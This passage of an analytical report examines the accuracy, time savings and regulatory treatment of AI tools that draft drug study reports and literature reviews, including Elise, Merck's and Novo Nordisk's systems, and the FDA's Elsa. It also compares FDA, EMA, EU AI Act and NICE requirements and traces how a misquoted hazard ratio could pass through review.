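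These rates apply only partly to software like Elise. *AA-Omniscience* gives the models no documents or search tools, so they have to answer from memory. A model that extracts data from a trial report has the answer in the text it is given, and its typical errors are reading the wrong row or taking a figure for the wrong group of patients. Nested Knowledge's model invented nothing but still got 13% of the items wrong, and a low guessing rate would not have prevented those errors.

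Guessing does matter when the answer is missing. The search step may have missed the right passage, or the paper may never have reported the number of deaths. The model is then in much the same position as in the recall test, and one that tends to guess may fill the cell with a plausible answer instead of leaving it blank. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied passages reduces this risk, but how much depends on the model. Biolevate's customers could test this by counting how often Elise fills cells that should be empty.

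Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported in September on a test closer to this work. In GDP.pdf, created by the company Surge AI, models answer questions about 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion that experts wrote for that task. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2%.

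These pass rates understate how much the models get right. The test has 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task if there is one task per document. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a third of the tasks. That 92% is close to the 93.1% that otto-SR achieved in extraction. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the documents come from ten professional fields, but in both cases most details are right and many finished documents contain at least one mistake.

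### Specialist software against general models

The specialist tools in these experiments are often general models with extra software around them. otto-SR used a Google model to convert PDFs into text and two OpenAI models for the rest, and AutoIND ran on GPT-4 Turbo. Buyers pay for the surrounding software, which reads the files, gives the model instructions, organises the steps and keeps the records. Few studies have tested whether this software makes the answers more accurate than those the same model would give without it, using the same files.

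Sung and colleagues came closest in 2026, when they tested both GPT-5 and ASReviewLab, a screening program that learns from each decision a reviewer makes. Across ten reviews, ASReviewLab presented 89% of the included studies within the first 500 abstracts it showed for each review, or at most about 6% of the 80,298 abstracts in total. GPT-5 needed 15% of its abstracts to find a smaller share. This favours the specialist tool, but ASReviewLab started with three included studies and received the correct answer for every abstract it showed, while GPT-5 had one example and no feedback. Sung and colleagues also tested the two on different numbers of reviews. Neither tool met their standard, as ASReviewLab had not found 46 of the 419 included studies when they stopped.

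Nested Knowledge, however, is specialist software, and its screening program had lower recall than GPT-4.1 had inside otto-SR. The program learned from examples within a single review, a much older technique than asking a language model to apply the inclusion rules. A label such as "built for life sciences" covers very different methods, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

General models have also improved a great deal since most of these tests. Biolevate's own study compared Elise with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Current models can accept long documents and images of their pages, which may reduce the advantage that Biolevate attributes to its parser. But the best models still failed about two-thirds of the GDP.pdf tasks, so they make many mistakes that other software could catch. These tests can't establish whether Elise catches them, because they used other parsers,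 other instructions and mostly other models, and accuracy varied from 73% to 93% even among tools doing nominally the same job.

The case for specialist software is stronger on record-keeping. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues point out that general chatbots often lack audit trails, structured records and screening decisions that others can repeat. A drug company might reasonably pay for these even if the specialist tool read papers no better than a chatbot.

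## Use in drug companies and what regulators require

Large drug makers already send regulators study reports written partly with AI, and regulators use AI to read what companies send them. The public evidence on this daily use comes from the drug makers, their suppliers and the regulators. It is mostly about speed, and almost none includes error rates.

### Merck's study reports

Merck, whose venture fund invested in Biolevate, has its own software for drafting clinical study reports. A writer selects the trial's protocol and its statistical tables, listings and figures, and the software produces a 14-section draft for the writer to edit, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025), which describes a test of the software's accuracy.

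In June 2025, Merck announced that it had submitted its first live reports from the platform (Merck, 2025). A first draft that people have fully reviewed now takes an average of 80 hours instead of 180. This figure is more informative than most in the field because it includes human review. The software can produce a draft in as little as five minutes, about 0.1% of the 80 hours. Nearly all the remaining time is presumably human work, so a faster model would save almost no time.

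The calendar time fell further, from two or three weeks to three or four days. Doing 180 hours of work in two or three weeks takes about two people, and doing 80 hours in three or four working days takes about three, so some of the gain may come from putting more people on each draft at once. McKinsey, the consultancy that developed the platform with Merck, also describes redesigned processes and roles. Neither company separates the effect of those changes from that of the AI.

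Merck counts the hours only up to the reviewed first draft, so its figures exclude later rounds of comments and approval. If those rounds took a hypothetical 200 hours with or without AI, the total would fall from 380 hours to 280, a saving of 26%. Merck also reports 50% fewer errors in its drafts, but doesn't say how many there were before. Its figure combines errors in data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography. The types of error matter as much as the number, since a report with 20 misplaced commas is better than one with a single wrong result.

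McKinsey says the platform took 18 months to develop, and Merck credits a team of more than 80 people with producing the first live reports. If 80 people had each spent half their time on it for 18 months, the project would have used about 100,000 hours. At 100 hours saved per report, Merck would need about 1,000 reports to save that many hours of writers' time, although filing for approval earlier could be worth far more. This is a good argument for buying from a supplier such as Biolevate, which can spread its costs over many customers. But Merck planned to extend its own platform across its late-stage trials by the end of 2025, so it probably has little need of Elise for those study reports.

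### Novo Nordisk's ten minutes

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has a similar system, NovoScribe, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models and a database from the software company MongoDB. Both suppliers advertise that it cut the time to produce a study report to ten minutes. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* puts the earlier time at more than ten weeks, and MongoDB's *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes* puts it at 12 weeks.

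The ten minutes can't include human review. Going from ten working weeks to ten minutes would cut the time by more than 99.9%, yet Anthropic also quotes Waheed Jowiya, a digitalisation director at Novo Nordisk, who puts the cut in writing time at 90%. Anthropic adds that review cycles have halved. If writing and review used to take ten weeks each, a report would now take six weeks instead of 20, and review would account for five of the six. That would still be an excellent result, but the whole process would be only a little over three times faster.

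Anthropic reports "positive feedback from regulators" but doesn't name or quote any, and it gives no error rate. Part of NovoScribe's design should still help with accuracy. It combines retrieved passages with expert-approved text and trial-specific variables, so the language model has less text to write on its own.

Some suppliers make more modest claims. Timothy Martin of Yseop, which sells AI writing software to drug makers, told Drug Discovery and Development that savings on study reports and similar documents can reach 50% to 70%, but that around 30% is more typical for drafting a study report. The 30% is fairly credible because a seller has little reason to understate its typical result. Orange's "up to 50%" for Biolevate is plausible by comparison if it refers to drafting. Biolevate's 16-fold claim is about literature reviews, for which no drug maker seems to have published comparable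 hours.

Tanabe Pharma, a Japanese company, answers regulators' questions with the help of RegBot, an AI tool that runs on Tanabe's own servers and finds precedents in regulators' past reviews. Nassar (2026), in *AI agents in action*, quotes Tanabe's praise for the tool but gives no measurements. RegBot comes from SciBite, which belongs to Elsevier. Elsevier, a publisher and one of Biolevate's named customers, therefore also sells regulatory AI.

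None of these accounts mentions an abandoned project or a document that a regulator returned because of an AI error. Companies rarely publicize either, so the published savings probably overstate the average. *From Documents to Decisions* (Patel, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IQVIA staff, acknowledges that AI's gains are "not consistently realized across settings or at scale", even though IQVIA has its own products to sell.

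### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Faster drafting can move the bottleneck in a regulatory department to checking, because a person still has to sign off on what Elise produces. Suppose writers finish three reports a month and reviewers can check four. If software triples the writers' output to nine, the department can still release only four. Its output rises by a third, and the backlog grows by five drafts each month.

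A manager can train more reviewers, which takes years, or ask the existing ones to spend less time on each report. Asking for faster reviews is tempting when the drafts read well and most of the numbers are right. Reviewers in that department would have to cut their time per report by more than half to keep up. Elise's source links may speed up checking, but Biolevate has not published how much time they save.

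### Regulators' own AI tools

The FDA launched an assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help its staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and review trial protocols. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* recounts CNN interviews with six current and former employees. Three found Elsa useful for tasks such as meeting notes, but three reported that it made up studies. One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

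Those complaints concern an early version. The FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). In May 2026 the agency released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The FDA says its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs, but its announcement includes no accuracy figures.

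AI use is widespread at the FDA. In December 2025 the agency said more than 70% of its staff used Elsa voluntarily. In April 2026 the US health secretary told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers used AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. The two figures cover different groups and possibly different tools, so they don't establish a rise. The agency's only published efficiency gain is as vague as Biolevate's. An official said AI lets the FDA process public requests for its records "85% more efficiently", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*.

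The FDA has fewer people to do this verification than it used to. The government dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some the next month. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Athni also warns that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may gradually lose the skill to notice errors in them.

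The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the whole European Union, has introduced AI more cautiously. Its main published tool, Scientific Explorer, searches the agency's past scientific advice and, since March 2026, documents on initial applications to sell a drug. EMA's *Scientific Explorer frequently asked questions* strongly advises assessors to check the tool's results against the source documents. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists 61 possible uses of AI that national regulators and the EMA collected in 2025, including drafting, summarising and quality checks, but gives no error rates. Its examples of tools in use, which are not exhaustive, include a set from the Swedish regulator but not Elise, so they do not support Biolevate's claim to have "the regulators" as partners.

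### American rules

The FDA published its main text on AI in drug development, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, as a draft in January 2025. The agency's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still describes it as a draft, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal duties.

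The draft covers AI that produces information to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI for "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Whether the draft covers Elise depends on the task. Turning a finished statistical table into sentences seems to be outside its scope. Extracting numbers from 40 published trials for a new combined analysis is probably covered if the company uses the analysis to argue that its drug works. A drafting tool that misquotes a trial's main result is harder to place, because the error makes the report wrong without making the trial less reliable. The FDA asks companies that are unsure to contact it early.

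For uses within its scope, the draft recommends seven steps. A company defines the question, describes the AI's role in answering it and assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the AI and how harmful a wrong decision would be. The company then plans tests that match the risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the AI is good enough for that role. For a literature review with Elise, the tests could include comparing a sample of the numbers Elise extracted with answers two people had agreed on.

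The drug maker is responsible for errors. The draft addresses its recommendations to the "sponsor", the company or person that takes responsibility for a trial or files the application. A software supplier such as Biolevate normally does neither. On the FDA's application form, a company representative certifies that the contents have been reviewed and are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. Only a wilfully false statement is a crime, but an honest copying error can still lead to questions and delay. The FDA does not appear to require a company to disclose that AI drafted a report if that use is outside the draft's scope.

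More rules may be coming, but the timing is uncertain. The FDA's drug centre plans guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical trials, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. But the commissioner who championed AI has left, as have Walsh and the acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, listed as a contact in the 2025 draft, has left too, and called the agency's AI leadership structure "unclear" in Bilodeau (2026), *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*. People looking for the rules on the FDA's website will now find AI called "super intelligence" there, under an executive order that the FDA (2026) cites.

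### European rules and NICE

The EMA's main text on AI, *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is final but not legally binding. It makes the company applying for approval responsible for ensuring that its AI models and data are fit for purpose. It specifically covers AI that drafts or translates product information (the official prescribing information and the patient leaflet). The EMA expects companies to have people closely supervise these tools and check that the text is factually correct before submission. The paper does not single out study reports in the same way, but a company would struggle to justify checking them less carefully than the leaflet they support.

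European regulators know that companies write with AI. The AI Observatory report records discussions in 2024 and 2025 about using it to draft submissions and answer regulators' questions, but keeps the names of the tools confidential. In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development. Al-Faruque's *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (2026) reports that they call for a risk-based approach across a drug's whole life. The principles deal more with evidence than with writing, and they do not require AI-drafted text to be labelled. Osborne Clarke's *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026) notes that coordinated European guidance is under way.

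The EU AI Act covers only a small subset of the AI that life sciences companies use, according to *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* (Sommer and Chatzidimitriadou, 2024). Its list of high-risk uses does not include drafting study reports. The article on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025, was broader and required companies that provide or use AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough. Duties for general-purpose models began that August, but they fall mainly on the models' developers. The Act also requires disclosure of some AI-written text that informs the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

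NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service in England, asks for more disclosure than either drug regulator does when companies use AI for drafting. In a position statement from August 2024, it tells companies to declare their use of AI in producing evidence, justify the choice of method and explain how people were involved. It also says AI should support human reviewers, not replace them. A company that used Elise to screen 3,000 abstracts for a NICE submission would need to describe that step and the checks on it. The company would also have to defend the evidence itself, whichever software it used.

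### One wrong hazard ratio

Suppose a cancer trial's statistical table gives a hazard ratio of 0.87 for all patients (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.05) and 0.68 for patients under 65 (0.50 to 0.92). If an AI-drafted study report gives 0.68 as the result for the whole trial, the drug seems to reduce the rate of worsening or death by 32%. The correct estimate is 13%, which could easily be due to chance.

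| Stage | Who should catch it | How | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Medical writer | Opens the source link and reads the row label | The linked table does contain 0.68 |
| Internal review | Trial statistician | Compares the text with the main analysis | Has too many drafts to check |
| Sign-off | Senior doctor or other signatory | Compares the conclusion with the trial's known result | Relies on the earlier checks |
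| US approval | FDA statistician | Recalculates the ratio from patients' data | Has limited time |
| EU approval | EMA assessors | Compare the text with the company's tables | May not have the patients' data |
| Payment decision | Independent reviewers for NICE or another body | Compare the economic model with the trial's tables | May trust a figure that regulators have accepted |

The trial statistician is the best safeguard, because that person knows the main result without looking it up. The writer may be less likely to notice the error, since the number, the link and the table all look right. In the consultancy Deloitte's outline of AI-assisted report writing, specialists in statistics, safety and science review the draft before the drug company clears it for submission.

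Comparing documents might not help either. People writing the application's summaries from the statistical tables would use 0.87, and someone would notice the conflict with the study report. But if software drafts the summaries from the report, every document will contain 0.68 and there will be no conflict to notice. An FDA reviewer who asks Elsa to summarise the report could also get 0.68. A company can reduce this risk by using ordinary software, rather than a language model, to select its most important results from the statistical output and copy them into fixed places in each document.

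The FDA is more likely than the EMA to find the error, if it has the staff. It normally receives individual patients' data with an application, so its statisticians can repeat the main analysis. The EMA has traditionally relied more on companies' own analyses, although it has been piloting the use of patient data.

Payers' reviewers can be demanding too. In a joint European assessment of a drug from Ipsen, they found enough evidence for only one of eight comparisons, and "major, general uncertainties" even for that one, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Reviewers who examine methods this closely might still miss one misquoted number.

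The drug maker is responsible for the error at every stage. It might be able to claim its losses from Biolevate, depending on their contract, but regulators would still expect the drug maker to correct the error. In the EU, the European Commission can fine the holder of an EU-wide approval up to 5% of its yearly EU turnover if it negligently or deliberately included inaccurate information in its application. A record of who checked the hazard ratio, and against which table, could therefore be important evidence of whether the company was negligent.

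### Selling in both markets

Biolevate's new customers in the United States will face fewer AI-specific demands when they use Elise only to draft documents. They will still need a validated system with an audit trail, because FDA rules on electronic records require both for many of the records behind an application. If they use Elise to produce new evidence, the FDA's draft may call for formal tests of its accuracy. Biolevate could make those tests easier by supplying its own results for each version of the software.

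Elise's literature reviews for health technology assessment are more relevant to the European market. The United States has no national equivalent of NICE, so many American drug makers need such reviews mainly when they sell abroad. If they submit one to NICE, they would have to follow its disclosure rules, even if they bought the software in Boston. Biolevate can serve both markets with the same records of searches, rejected studies and human corrections, but it would need to let customers export them in a form that an outside reviewer can follow.
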